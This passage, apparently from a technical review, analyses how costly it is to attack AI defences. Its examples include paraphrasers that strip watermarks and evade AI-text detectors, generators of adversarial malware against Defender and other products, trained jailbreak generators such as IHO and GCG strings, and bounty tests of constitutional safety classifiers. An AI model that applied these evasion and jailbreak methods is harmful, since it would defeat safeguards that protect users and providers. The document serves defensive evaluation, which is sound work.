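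They tested it on four detectors, two of which were not used in training. The average AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one, fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Guessing would give 0.5, so the detectors tended to rate the rewritten texts as slightly more human than the human-written ones. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, the detectors caught 2.4% of the rewritten texts on average. The two not used in training caught 0.2% and 8.9%.

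Three of these detectors relied on old models. One was trained to recognise GPT-2 output, another compared two versions of GPT-2, and the third used a model from 2021. An AUROC of 0.79 before any attack is also mediocre. A school that uses a free detector of this kind should take the result seriously, but a newer commercial detector might resist the attack better.

Watermarks are meant to be harder to defeat. A provider uses a secret key to nudge its model's choice of words, and a detector with the same key looks for the resulting pattern. The security claim is that nobody can remove the pattern without making the text noticeably worse, so the defence relies on attackers losing text quality instead of needing a lot of computing.

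Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, tested that claim with an attacker who knows how the watermark works but has no access to the provider's key, model or detector. They used their own keys to watermark text from an open model, had a small model paraphrase it, and trained that model to produce versions that lost the watermark but kept the quality. This took less than seven hours on one graphics card and cost at most \$10. When tested on text from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, the trained paraphrasers evaded each of the four main watermarks in the study more than 96% of the time, with little loss of quality. Paraphrasers trained against one watermark also evaded others.

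Keeping the key secret didn't help, because the paraphraser had learned to disturb the pattern under many different keys. Spread over 1,000 texts, the training adds about a cent to the cost of cleaning each one.

Here a generator succeeds where search could not, however much compute it used, because search needs feedback on each attempt and this attacker can't query the provider's detector. The attacker instead trains the paraphraser in advance, using feedback from watermarks the attacker controls, and the training carries over to the provider's watermark. Ranganath and Ramesh's model likewise needs no detector once trained. A provider that restricts access to its detector stops attackers from searching against it, but has no queries to count or block when they use a generator trained elsewhere.

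## Compare published cases: malware detectors

An altered program has to run, whereas a reworded essay only has to read well. Many published studies of attacks on malware detectors check only whether the altered file gets past the detector, not whether it still runs.

Malware detectors are also harder to study than image classifiers. Many are commercial products whose makers keep the model secret, and detectors often scan the file and also monitor the program as it runs. Security products commonly upload suspicious files for analysis, so an attacker who tests files on one may give the vendor samples to learn from.

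Malware authors may also have less use for a generator than spammers do, because one file that gets through can go to thousands of victims until the vendor learns to recognise it. An attacker who needs only a few new files a month will take a long time to recover the one-time cost of a generator.

### Feature space and problem space

A detector that uses machine learning works on a list of numbers, called features, that software extracts from the file. A feature might be 1 if the program calls a certain system function and 0 if it doesn't. Feature space is the set of all such lists, and problem space is the set of real files. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the step between them as a function

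$$\varphi: \mathcal{Z} \to \mathcal{X}, \qquad x = \varphi(z)$$

where $z$ is a file in the problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ and $x$ is its list of features in the feature space $\mathcal{X}$.

An attacker can easily find a list $x'$ that the detector accepts, but then needs a working file $z'$ with $\varphi(z')$ equal or close to $x'$. There may be no such file, and the attacker can't find one by running $\varphi$ backwards. For software, $\varphi$ usually has no gradient, so the attacker also can't trace the detector's score back to the file as Tricker could with pixels. Changing the file to add one feature often adds others too, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

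"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" sets four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically, the altered program must still do its job, it must look plausible to a human analyst, and the changes must survive routine clean-up of the file. It is hard to verify that the program still does its job, because no general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers have to rely on tests.

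*A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2021) found that existing methods mainly addressed evading detection, not keeping the file working. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), some changes made to a file's features are also lost when the features are converted back into a file.

Altered malware that still works can take little computing to make. Pierazzi and colleagues built a search attack that met their own conditions and used it on two research detectors for Android apps, one of them specially hardened. The attack took a few minutes per app on average. At three minutes each, 1,000 altered apps would take about two days on one machine, so the computing an attack required gave these detectors little protection for a generator to remove.

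### MalGAN changed lists, not programs

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) describes MalGAN, the best-known malware generator. Hu and Tan trained it on lists of 160 features, each recording whether a program calls a particular system function. The attacker knows which features the target detector uses and can see how it classifies programs, but knows nothing else about it.

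Training alternates between two networks. The generator takes a malware feature list $m$ and some random numbers $z$, and proposes features to add. The target labels the altered lists, along with some benign programs, and a surrogate learns to imitate those labels. The generator then learns to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{m, z}\big[\log D(G(m, z))\big]$$

where $G(m, z)$ is the altered list and $D$ is the surrogate's estimate of the probability that it is malware. The generator never removes a feature, because a program that loses a function it needs may stop working.

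Hu and Tan tested six kinds of detector. Before the attack, these caught 92% to 96% of the malware in the test set. Afterwards, none caught more than 0.2% when the detector and MalGAN were trained on the same programs, or 2.1% when they were trained on different ones. A gradient-based search did far worse against one of the six, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), which still caught 91% of the lists the search had altered. The search used a surrogate trained only on unaltered programs, while MalGAN kept training its surrogate on the target's classifications of the latest altered lists.

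The objection to these results is that Hu and Tan never built a program from any of the altered lists. Adding features without removing any makes it more plausible that a working program exists for each list, but doesn't prove it. *StratDef* (2022), a paper on defending malware detectors, repeats a warning from earlier work that adversarial malware may not always function. The problem persists in *Mal-D2GAN* (2025), a successor to MalGAN that uses an additional detector in training but still represents each program as a list of 160 numbers.

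Working on lists also hides much of the one-time cost. Hu and Tan had about 180,000 programs, of which some 30% were malware, and used 60% of the total to train MalGAN in their main test. Detection by the random forest fell to about zero near the 40th pass through the data. If each pass altered every malware sample once, the target had to label about

$$180{,}000 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 40 \approx 1.3 \text{ million}$$

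altered lists. That is trivial for a small model on the attacker's own machine. With a commercial product, each list would have to become a working file, and the attacker would have to get a verdict on it without alerting the vendor.

MalGAN is therefore good evidence that a generator can learn to fool a simple classifier from its verdicts alone, but it provides very little evidence about how much effort it takes to get a real program past a real product.

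### Learned attacks limited to realistic changes

Later generators worked directly on malware files. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) trained a language model to alter the files without access to the detector's design or confidence scores, and evaded three research detectors. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes generators without inside knowledge of the detector as typically slower, and possibly less successful, than those that have it.

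*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of learning with search. Every attack in the study chooses from the same fixed list of changes, each tied to real code and meant to leave the app's behaviour intact, so differences in success come from how the attacks choose.

McFadden and colleagues' generator is a policy, a small network that takes an app's current features and selects either another change or submission to the target. They trained it by reinforcement learning on a surrogate, and the target returns only a verdict of benign or malicious. They tested it on seven Android detectors with three sets of features, and allowed 20 tries per app. The table shows the results when the surrogate closely resembles the target, and the average over all 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target. Tries per success is the average number of tries divided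 by the success rate.

| Attack | Similar surrogate: success | Tries per success | All pairings: success | Tries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 96.6% | 3.7 | 78.8% | 9.4 |
| Best search | 77.7% | 8.4 | 65.2% | 14.3 |
| Random changes | 62.6% | 16.0 | 59.4% | 17.5 |
| Policy used on the surrogate, one try on the target | 59.4% | 1.7 | 43.3% | 2.3 |

Most of the learned policy's success on the average target doesn't depend on learning. Random changes evade detection 59.4% of the time, and training adds about 19 points and roughly halves the number of tries. That reduction is useful, but far smaller than the thousandfold cuts in production time reported for text and image generators. The effort of searching for an evasion did little to protect most of these detectors, as with the language models that plain sampling could break.

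Learning an attack policy helped much more against the hardest of the seven detectors, which was trained by reinforcement learning. With a similar surrogate, random changes evaded this detector 16.8% of the time and no search did better than 34%, while the learned policy reached 90.2%. A defender who had tested it only with random changes and search would have thought it fairly strong. The policy's success dropped to 41.1% when the surrogate differed from the detector in design, features and training period, so the attacker's choice of surrogate also made a large difference.

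The attack in the last row of the table comes closest to using no queries. The attacker alters each app until it gets past the surrogate, then sends it to the target once. This gets fewer apps past the target than the full policy does, but it uses the fewest tries per success of any attack in the table. A limit on tries would hardly affect an attacker who has many pieces of malware and doesn't mind which of them get through. An attacker who needs one particular program to pass does better with the full policy after about three tries.

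McFadden and colleagues worked out the effect of each change in advance and then ran the attacks on feature lists, so the evidence that the altered apps would still work comes from the design of the changes, not from running each app. The seven detectors are research models that analyse a file without running it, so a commercial product might catch an app that gets past all of them.

However, the test used only malware that every detector had caught unaltered, which excluded a lot of malware. Even without an attack, the detectors misclassified 63.8% of the malware from 2022. The policy's success rate rose to 89.4% against two-year-old detectors and 95.4% against three-year-old ones. For an operator with an old detector, its age is probably a bigger problem than generators.

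### Commercial products

In 2025, Kyle Avery of the security firm Outflank trained a language model to write programs that evade Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial product that protects company computers. Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time*, which relays Avery's interview with the trade publication Dark Reading, reports that the work took about three months and that training cost \$1,500 to \$1,600. The model evaded Defender about 8% of the time, compared with about 1% or less for two general-purpose models. The article includes no response from Microsoft. Core Security's *Black Hat Session* lists Avery's talk at the Black Hat security conference for 6 August 2025 and describes a model of 7 billion parameters, to be released with the talk.

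A success rate of 8% means about 12 or 13 attempts per success, compared with 90 or more for the general-purpose models. Almost anyone could afford the computing. The three months of a specialist's time are a much larger obstacle, but only the first attacker faces it if the finished model is public.

The model did poorly in a later test. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) reports that 300 attempts with it produced 14 samples, of which one (7.1%) passed Windows Defender. One success in 300 attempts is far below 8%, though the two tests may have used different versions of the product and different definitions of an attempt. Most of the attempts failed before reaching the detector, because 286 produced no sample to test. Quoting 7.1% as the success rate would therefore understate the number of attempts an attacker needs per success about 21-fold.

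General-purpose AI agents have meanwhile reduced the time and effort that the search itself takes. *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents based on five lightweight models up to ten rounds, with feedback after each, to get a working program past a commercial product. The agents succeeded in 71 of 90 laboratory runs across six products, many in under half an hour. Three standard attack programs, each tried unaltered on all six products, had failed in 15 of the 18 tests.

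This is the strongest evidence here that files can pass and still work, because each program had to run on a protected computer and carry out a set of commands. It is evidence about search, however, since the agents started afresh for each product and no trained generator was involved. The rate also isn't directly comparable with Avery's. A model that succeeds 8% of the time would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 57% of the time, since

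$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 0.57$$

and an agent that learns from each failure should do better than that. Yuan and colleagues also counted a run as a success if the product raised an alert but didn't stop the program. A company whose staff respond quickly to alerts could still catch some of these attacks.

The products differed a lot, and the most resistant one stopped 10 of 15 runs. But if a small model can often find a way past a product in half an hour, a trained generator would save an attacker little search time. A vendor who worries only about trained generators would then be overlooking attackers who don't need one.

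### What retraining does to the attacker's cost

Retraining a detector can make a generator obsolete, which turns part of the one-time cost into a recurring one. Let $F_u$ be the cost of retraining the generator after each update of the detector, and $n_u$ the number of successes the attacker gets before the next update. After the first version, the average cost per success is

$$\frac{F_u}{n_u} + k(g + t)$$

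where $k(g + t)$ is, as before, the cost of drawing and trying candidates until one works. A vendor can raise this cost by updating more often, which lowers $n_u$, or by making each update harder to learn around, which raises $F_u$ and $k$.

MalGAN's $F_u$ was small. When Hu and Tan retrained the random forest on altered lists, it caught all of them. They then retrained the generator, and detection fell back to zero within one pass through the data, compared with about 40 the first time. They repeated the cycle ten times with the same result. One pass uses about 32,000 altered lists, so an attacker with 1,000 successes between updates would need about 32 labelled lists per success. Hu and Tan concluded that vendors can't keep up, because collecting new malware takes them longer than retraining takes the attacker.

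That conclusion looks too pessimistic when attackers are limited to realistic changes. McFadden and colleagues put their Android detectors through 15 rounds of adversarial training, each time adding the altered samples from a newly trained policy. Afterwards, a new policy with full access to the detector evaded it only 9.9% of the time. When detectors were trained on samples from the best search instead, the learned policy still evaded them 62.4% of the time, probably because that search keeps making the same few changes.

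In the first month of use, the hardening lowered the detectors' average F1 score, which balances missed malware against false alarms, from 80.4 to 74.8.

Ordinary retraining gave much less protection against a saved policy. Monthly updates on new, unaltered samples cut the policy's success rate only from 93.9% to 88.5% over three years, although they greatly improved detection of ordinary malware. So a vendor's monthly updates can raise its detection scores while barely hindering an attacker who never retrains. Against hardened detectors, the same policy succeeded 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 20.6% after ordinary updates, unless the updates also included altered samples.

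The results probably differ from MalGAN's because of what the attacker could change. MalGAN could add any combination of 160 features, so it could always find another way to evade the detector. The policy had to choose from a fixed list of working changes, and the defender had trained on the same list. McFadden and colleagues tested how much this mattered by hardening detectors with only half of the list. An attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while one with the whole list succeeded 91.3% of the time.

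Requiring that files run therefore helps a defender only while the defender knows most of the changes that leave a file working. Against a hardened detector, the attacker's main task is finding new ones, which takes programming skill more than repeated queries. That task may be getting easier too, since Yuan and colleagues left the design of each program to the agents, which could draw on published techniques.

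## Check whether a generator built elsewhere would reach this system, and for how long

A low cost per attack matters only if the attacks work on the system being defended. Someone judging a defence against an existing generator therefore has to check whether the generator works on new requests, works on this system, and will keep working after the system's next update. A generator can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, AmpleGCG did very well on new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2024, but it rarely works on the newer models below.

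### New requests

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, ran one of the fullest tests of these questions. Their attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), trains a language model $A_\theta$ to write attack prompts, using only the target's answers and a judge model's scores. Let $b$ be a harmful request, $p$ a prompt, $y$ the answer from the target $M$, and $h(b, y)$ the judge's score, from 0 for harmless to 1 for very harmful. The aim of training is

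$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{b} \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim A_\theta(\cdot \mid b),\; y \sim M(\cdot \mid p)} \big[\, h(b, y) \,\big]$$

Like other generators that learn from a reward, IHO trains in rounds. The attacking model writes prompts, the target answers them, and the judge scores the answers. Training then makes the attacking model favour its high-scoring prompts over its low-scoring ones for the same request. The improved model writes the prompts for the next round.

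Under the team's settings, each trained attacker would need about 92,000 answers from the target. With small targets, writing, answering and judging one prompt took about 1.2 seconds, so all of them would take about 31 hours on one data-centre graphics card, plus training time.

Limbach and colleagues trained on 60 harmful requests and tested on 40 others, with up to 512 tries per request. They counted a request as broken if any answer scored above 0.8. The table shows results for the 40 test requests. "Detector" means a separate model that checks prompts and answers and replaces harmful output with a refusal. LAT and CAT are two kinds of adversarial training.

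| Target | New GCG search | AmpleGCG (2024) | Jailbreak-R1 (2025) | IHO, trained on this target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% | 7% | 78% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 25% | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | not applicable | 0% | 55% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60% | 0% | 68% | 80% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 0% | 17% | 72% |
| Circuit Breakers with detector | not applicable | 0% | 10% | 57% |
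| LAT | 10% | 0% | 38% | 45% |
| CAT | 0% | 0% | 45% | 53% |

IHO succeeded on 72% of the new requests to the Circuit Breakers model, compared with 62% of its training requests. The new requests were probably a little easier, since other attacks also tended to do better on them. An untrained attacker of the same type succeeded on only 25% of the new requests, so by this judge most of IHO's success came from what it had learned from other requests. But the test used only 40 requests, so IHO's true success rate on new requests could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 84%.

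Both sets of requests cover the same ten categories of harm, so the test can't show how IHO would do on an unfamiliar subject. But unfamiliarity may offer a defender little protection. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 100 GCG strings for each of 100 requests on four small open models, then tried each string on the other requests. Similarity in meaning between requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some strings failed on the request they came from but worked on others. Success depended more on the request under attack, since some requests were consistently easier to break than others.

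### New targets

Limbach and colleagues also tested each trained attacker on models it had not been trained against. The attacks transferred well between models of similar robustness but poorly between models of unequal robustness. Attackers trained on weakly defended models failed against strong defences, and those trained on strongly defended models did worse than expected against weak defences.

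The most worrying result for the operator of a hosted model is an exception to this pattern. GLM-5.3-Flash is a commercial reasoning model whose provider screens requests with an undisclosed classifier. An IHO attacker trained on the open model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5% of requests to GLM within 128 tries, according to the automated judge. An IHO attacker trained on GLM itself succeeded on 85%, the untrained attacker on 27.5%, and Jailbreak-R1 on 22.5%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 40 requests, so the attacker trained on Qwen may have beaten the one trained on GLM by only three requests. Limbach and colleagues suggest that training went better on Qwen because it gives harmful answers more often, which gives the attacker more to learn from. Someone can therefore do all of the training elsewhere and send requests to the hosted service only once the generator is finished.

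**The human check.** One of the researchers labelled up to 100 of the answers that the judge had counted as successes, for each combination of attack and target, without knowing which combination they came from. If a share $\hat{p}$ of them were truly harmful, and the judge had passed $K$ answers to a request, the corrected chance that the attack broke that request is

$$1 - (1 - \hat{p})^K$$

The corrected success rates were lower, especially on Circuit Breakers. IHO still did clearly better than the untrained attacker, and its success rate on GLM stayed high. But the check seems to cover the attacker trained on GLM and not the one transferred from Qwen, so the 92.5% still comes from an automated judge. The correction also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If 30% of passed answers are truly harmful, a request with ten passed answers is given a 97% chance of having been broken,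 even if the judge made the same mistake ten times.

The largest error found by the human check concerned the untrained attacker. On Circuit Breakers, its success rate was 36.7% according to the judge and 11.7% according to the human labels.

IHO was trained with the same judge that scored the main results, so a second judge is a useful test. On the new requests to the Circuit Breakers model, IHO succeeded 60% of the time under the second judge and the untrained attacker 50%. With the detector, the rates were 35% and 30%. Most of IHO's advantage on these two targets disappears under this judge, although it may have overcounted the untrained attacker's successes. On the two adversarially trained models, IHO scored 53% on each, compared with 33% and 28% for the untrained attacker. The evidence that IHO's training carries over to new requests is therefore stronger for those models than for Circuit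 Breakers.

Limbach and colleagues planned to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant for this kind of testing. They then dropped Anthropic's models from the plan for similar reasons. Monitoring can therefore stop an attack during development, and published transfer results may come mostly from providers that are slower to close accounts. A trained IHO attacker would be harder to spot, because in the team's comparison it needed about 11 tries per request to break 30% of requests, while Jailbreak-R1 needed 71.

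### Why other studies found little transfer

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) reports a much more reassuring result. The team used GCG to find strings on one or more open models, then tried the strings on 13. Developers had trained six of these for safety with preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Strings found on the source models that Zou and colleagues had used barely raised the success rate on those six. Strings did not even transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat. Models trained to refuse using only example answers were much easier to break, and most strings that worked on them also worked on new requests from other collections.

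Meade and colleagues reproduced several of the original GCG transfer results when they used the original setup, so they attribute the difference mainly to their wider choice of models. The results also differ partly because their strings often had little effect even on the model they were optimized against. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, strings optimized directly against the model raised the attack success rate by only 4 percentage points.

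The number of tries also matters. Meade and colleagues made three strings for each set of source models, whereas IHO could send 512 prompts per request. *SALSA*'s strings seldom worked in one try but broke nearly every request within 100 tries. Meade and colleagues' findings are therefore good evidence about an attacker who copies a string from a paper, but weak evidence about one who can keep drawing new strings from a generator.

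A defender can partly predict transfer from how similar two models are. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each model, they recorded which prompts had the most similar internal representations, as a set $G$ of pairs. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their sets:

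$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

In a test of 33 kinds of jailbreak on 313 requests, a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another better when the two models were more similar. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, so high similarity to a public model is a clear warning. Low similarity gives little reassurance, because some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer.

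Keeping a model private doesn't stop an attacker from building a similar one. Angell and colleagues trained surrogates to imitate another model's answers to harmless requests, and attacks built on those surrogates transferred better. A filter that looks for harmful requests isn't designed to block this kind of copying.

### A proposed cause

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines the inside of the model to explain why one meaningless string can work on many requests. The input to a chat model ends with a few fixed markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Before the model writes the first word of the reply, its attention mechanism gathers information from the earlier text into these positions. Normally much of that information comes from the request, which allows the model's safety training to take effect. A successful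 GCG string supplies so much of the information that the request has little influence. If the string does this regardless of the request, the attacker can reuse it.

When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the string to the markers, the jailbreaks consistently failed. They also found that, among 350 strings tested on Gemma-2-2B, those that dominated the markers more strongly tended to work on more requests. The correlation was moderate, at 0.55, so other causes probably matter too.

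Ben-Tov and colleagues also used the finding to test a defence, weakening the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's text to the markers. The success rate of a set of GCG prompts fell from about 60% to 9% on Gemma-2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on general tests fell by about two points or less. The attack strings were made before the change, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do by adapting to it.

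This explanation covers reuse across requests on the same model, but it doesn't establish why a string made on one model works on another. Other kinds of jailbreak may also work differently. Ball and colleagues studied transfer across both requests and models using the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Strings that pushed a model's activity strongly away from this pattern transferred best. Strings from the better-defended Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen2.5 more often than Qwen2.5 strings worked on Llama 3.2, whereas IHO lost effectiveness in both directions.

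### Defended models as surrogates

Defences can share weaknesses too, and the most extensive evidence is for images. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) built attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers and tried them on other classifiers of both kinds. The table shows the share of altered photographs that the targets still labelled correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

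| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

A defender who had tested an adversarially trained classifier only with attacks from ordinary models would have expected it to keep about 48% accuracy. Attacks from another adversarially trained model left it with 13%.

The size of this effect is doubtful, because the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that changes this large can damage a picture enough to confuse many models, even if the models share no weakness. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks and 181 models with limits of 4 and 8. Against defended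 targets, even the least effective defended surrogate beat the undefended ones, but by only 1.7 points on large photographs and 4.6 on small ones. Against undefended targets, undefended surrogates did better by 25 and 49 points, which contradicts the right-hand column of the table.

According to the studies, a fair test of a defended target needs a defended surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that testing only with undefended surrogates can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. The defended surrogate's robustness made little difference, so a tester doesn't need to find the most robust one.

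Wang, Zheng and colleagues found a larger effect for defences that clean an image before classifying it. With changes of at most 4 per pixel, an attack built on one such defence had an average success rate of 80.4% against others that used filtering, compression or diffusion models. Every defence used the same classifier, which probably helped the attacker. Still, a service that keeps its cleaning method secret, or switches between several at random, may be less protected than its operators expect. All three image studies relied mainly on search attacks. A generator could exploit the same weaknesses, though generators have tended to do worse than the best searches on defended classifiers.

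### After an update

A generator can become less effective over time. AmpleGCG succeeded on at least 90% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2024, but when Limbach and colleagues tested it, it succeeded on only 0% to 25% of requests, depending on the target, even with 512 tries. Jailbreak-R1, which is a year newer, succeeded on 68% to 88% of new requests to the undefended models, but on only 10% to 17% to models with Circuit Breakers.

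Part of AmpleGCG's decline comes from stricter judging. If an answer needs to score only 0.5 to count as a success, AmpleGCG's success rate rises from 25% to 62% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 20% on Llama-3-8B. On the five defended targets, it stays at 12% or less.

The undefended models still have the weakness that AmpleGCG exploited, since a new GCG search succeeded on 60% to 82% of the requests, but the strings the generator learned are out of date. An attacker could collect new strings and retrain it, which is the term $F_u$ in the earlier formula. New GCG searches also failed against Circuit Breakers and CAT, so retraining AmpleGCG on strings from GCG would probably not help against those defences.

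These comparisons mix the effect of time with that of moving to a different model. Comparing successive versions of the same model reduces this problem. *JailMeter* (2026) reports results for 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series. The methods generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a family. Larger models were sometimes easier to break with complicated prompts, because they were better at following such prompts.

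Updates can also make a model easier to attack. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two kinds of automated attack on three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests for each. Attempts succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on the newer Fable 5, and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Most of the rise between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came from an attack that rewords the request persuasively and gets no feedback. Its success rate went from 0.42% to 7.63%. However, Franco used a newer attacking model on Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the rise.

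Neither study used a saved generator, so neither shows how long one would keep working. They do show that a defender can't assume a generator that failed on the last version will also fail on the next. Changes smaller than a new version may also matter. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that the success of a fixed attack can rise or fall substantially when an operator gives the model a different role or tone. Rewriting a chatbot's standing instructions may therefore change whether an attack works, even if the model stays the same.

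### What a failed transfer shows

A failed test is evidence about one generator, with a given number of tries, on one version and configuration of the target. Within those limits, it can be convincing. AmpleGCG had 20,480 tries at the 40 new requests to Llama-3-8B, and no answer scored above 0.8. By the rule of thumb that FAR.AI used, its average chance of success per try is probably below 0.015%, so an attacker who downloads that generator and uses it unchanged is unlikely to succeed. However, IHO succeeded against the same model on 80% of the requests.

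Shorter tests often can't rule out even the generator they use. Suppose that a tester makes ten tries at each of 40 requests and all 400 fail. The true chance per try could still be about $3/400 = 0.75\%$. If every request had that chance and the tries were independent, an attacker with 512 tries would break

$$1 - (1 - 0.0075)^{512} \approx 98\%$$

of them. Unequal difficulty would lower that figure, but the ten-try test doesn't show by how much.

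A failure can also come from a mistake in the setup, such as a wrongly formatted prompt. The tester can check for this by running the generator on a model it is known to break. If it works there and fails on the system under test, the operator has some protection from people who reuse that generator, until someone makes a new one. Making one with IHO's method takes about 31 hours of computing on a small model, plus the training.

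## Find the deployed defences that rely on costly attacks

Few developers say that their defence relies on attacks being costly, so the person judging it usually has to work out whether it does. Sometimes a developer or paper documents this by stating that the defence works by making attacks slow or expensive. Otherwise the person has to infer it, usually from tests in which a less costly attack succeeded. That inference can be wrong, because the attack may have succeeded for a reason other than its lower cost.

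### Safety classifiers around language models

A safety classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) documents this defence's dependence on costly attacks. It states that the company's classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", and that full robustness is probably impossible for any model.

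*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, a prototype. The team wrote a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which they call a constitution. A language model trained only to be helpful then wrote requests and answers of each kind, and the team translated, paraphrased and disguised these to widen the range. They trained two classifiers on the results. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway.

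The team invited 405 people to test the prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The team offered up to \$15,000 for a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an unguarded model's answers. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions, though nine contained more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained more than five.

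Many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got answers that scored points through sheer length.

The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is the low end of an estimate. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and it relies partly on participants' own reports of their time.

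The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was not fit for use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. That figure comes from automated tests of the practical version. The bounty participants never attacked that version, so the 3,000 hours and the 0.38% describe two different systems. Anthropic also mentions a bounty programme in which someone found a universal jailbreak.

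In the successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the original two classifiers could miss harmful content that an attacker had split up or disguised, because an answer can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt. They replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier that reads the prompt and answer together, then looked for ways to run it with less compute.

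The final system starts with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's own internal activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. In the paper's example, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. The system smooths the probe's score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

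$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak is high-risk if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and universal if it gets the system to answer all eight.

| System | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
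|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but it is only about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table. The clearest gain is that screening uses less compute, which makes it practical to screen everything.

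### What an hours-based result supports

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of thumb that FAR.AI used, testers like these would need at least $1{,}736/3 \approx 580$ hours on average to find one. At an illustrative \$100 an hour, that would cost \$58,000. This estimate is useful for a skilled person who works the way the bounty participants did, but it has several limitations.

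The 183 active participants in the 2025 test spent 4,720 hours in total, but that averages only about 26 hours each. Testers later took an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks in a system with the same two-classifier design, and 100 hours to find the one for the exchange classifier. Many participants may therefore have stopped before they had a realistic chance of finding one.

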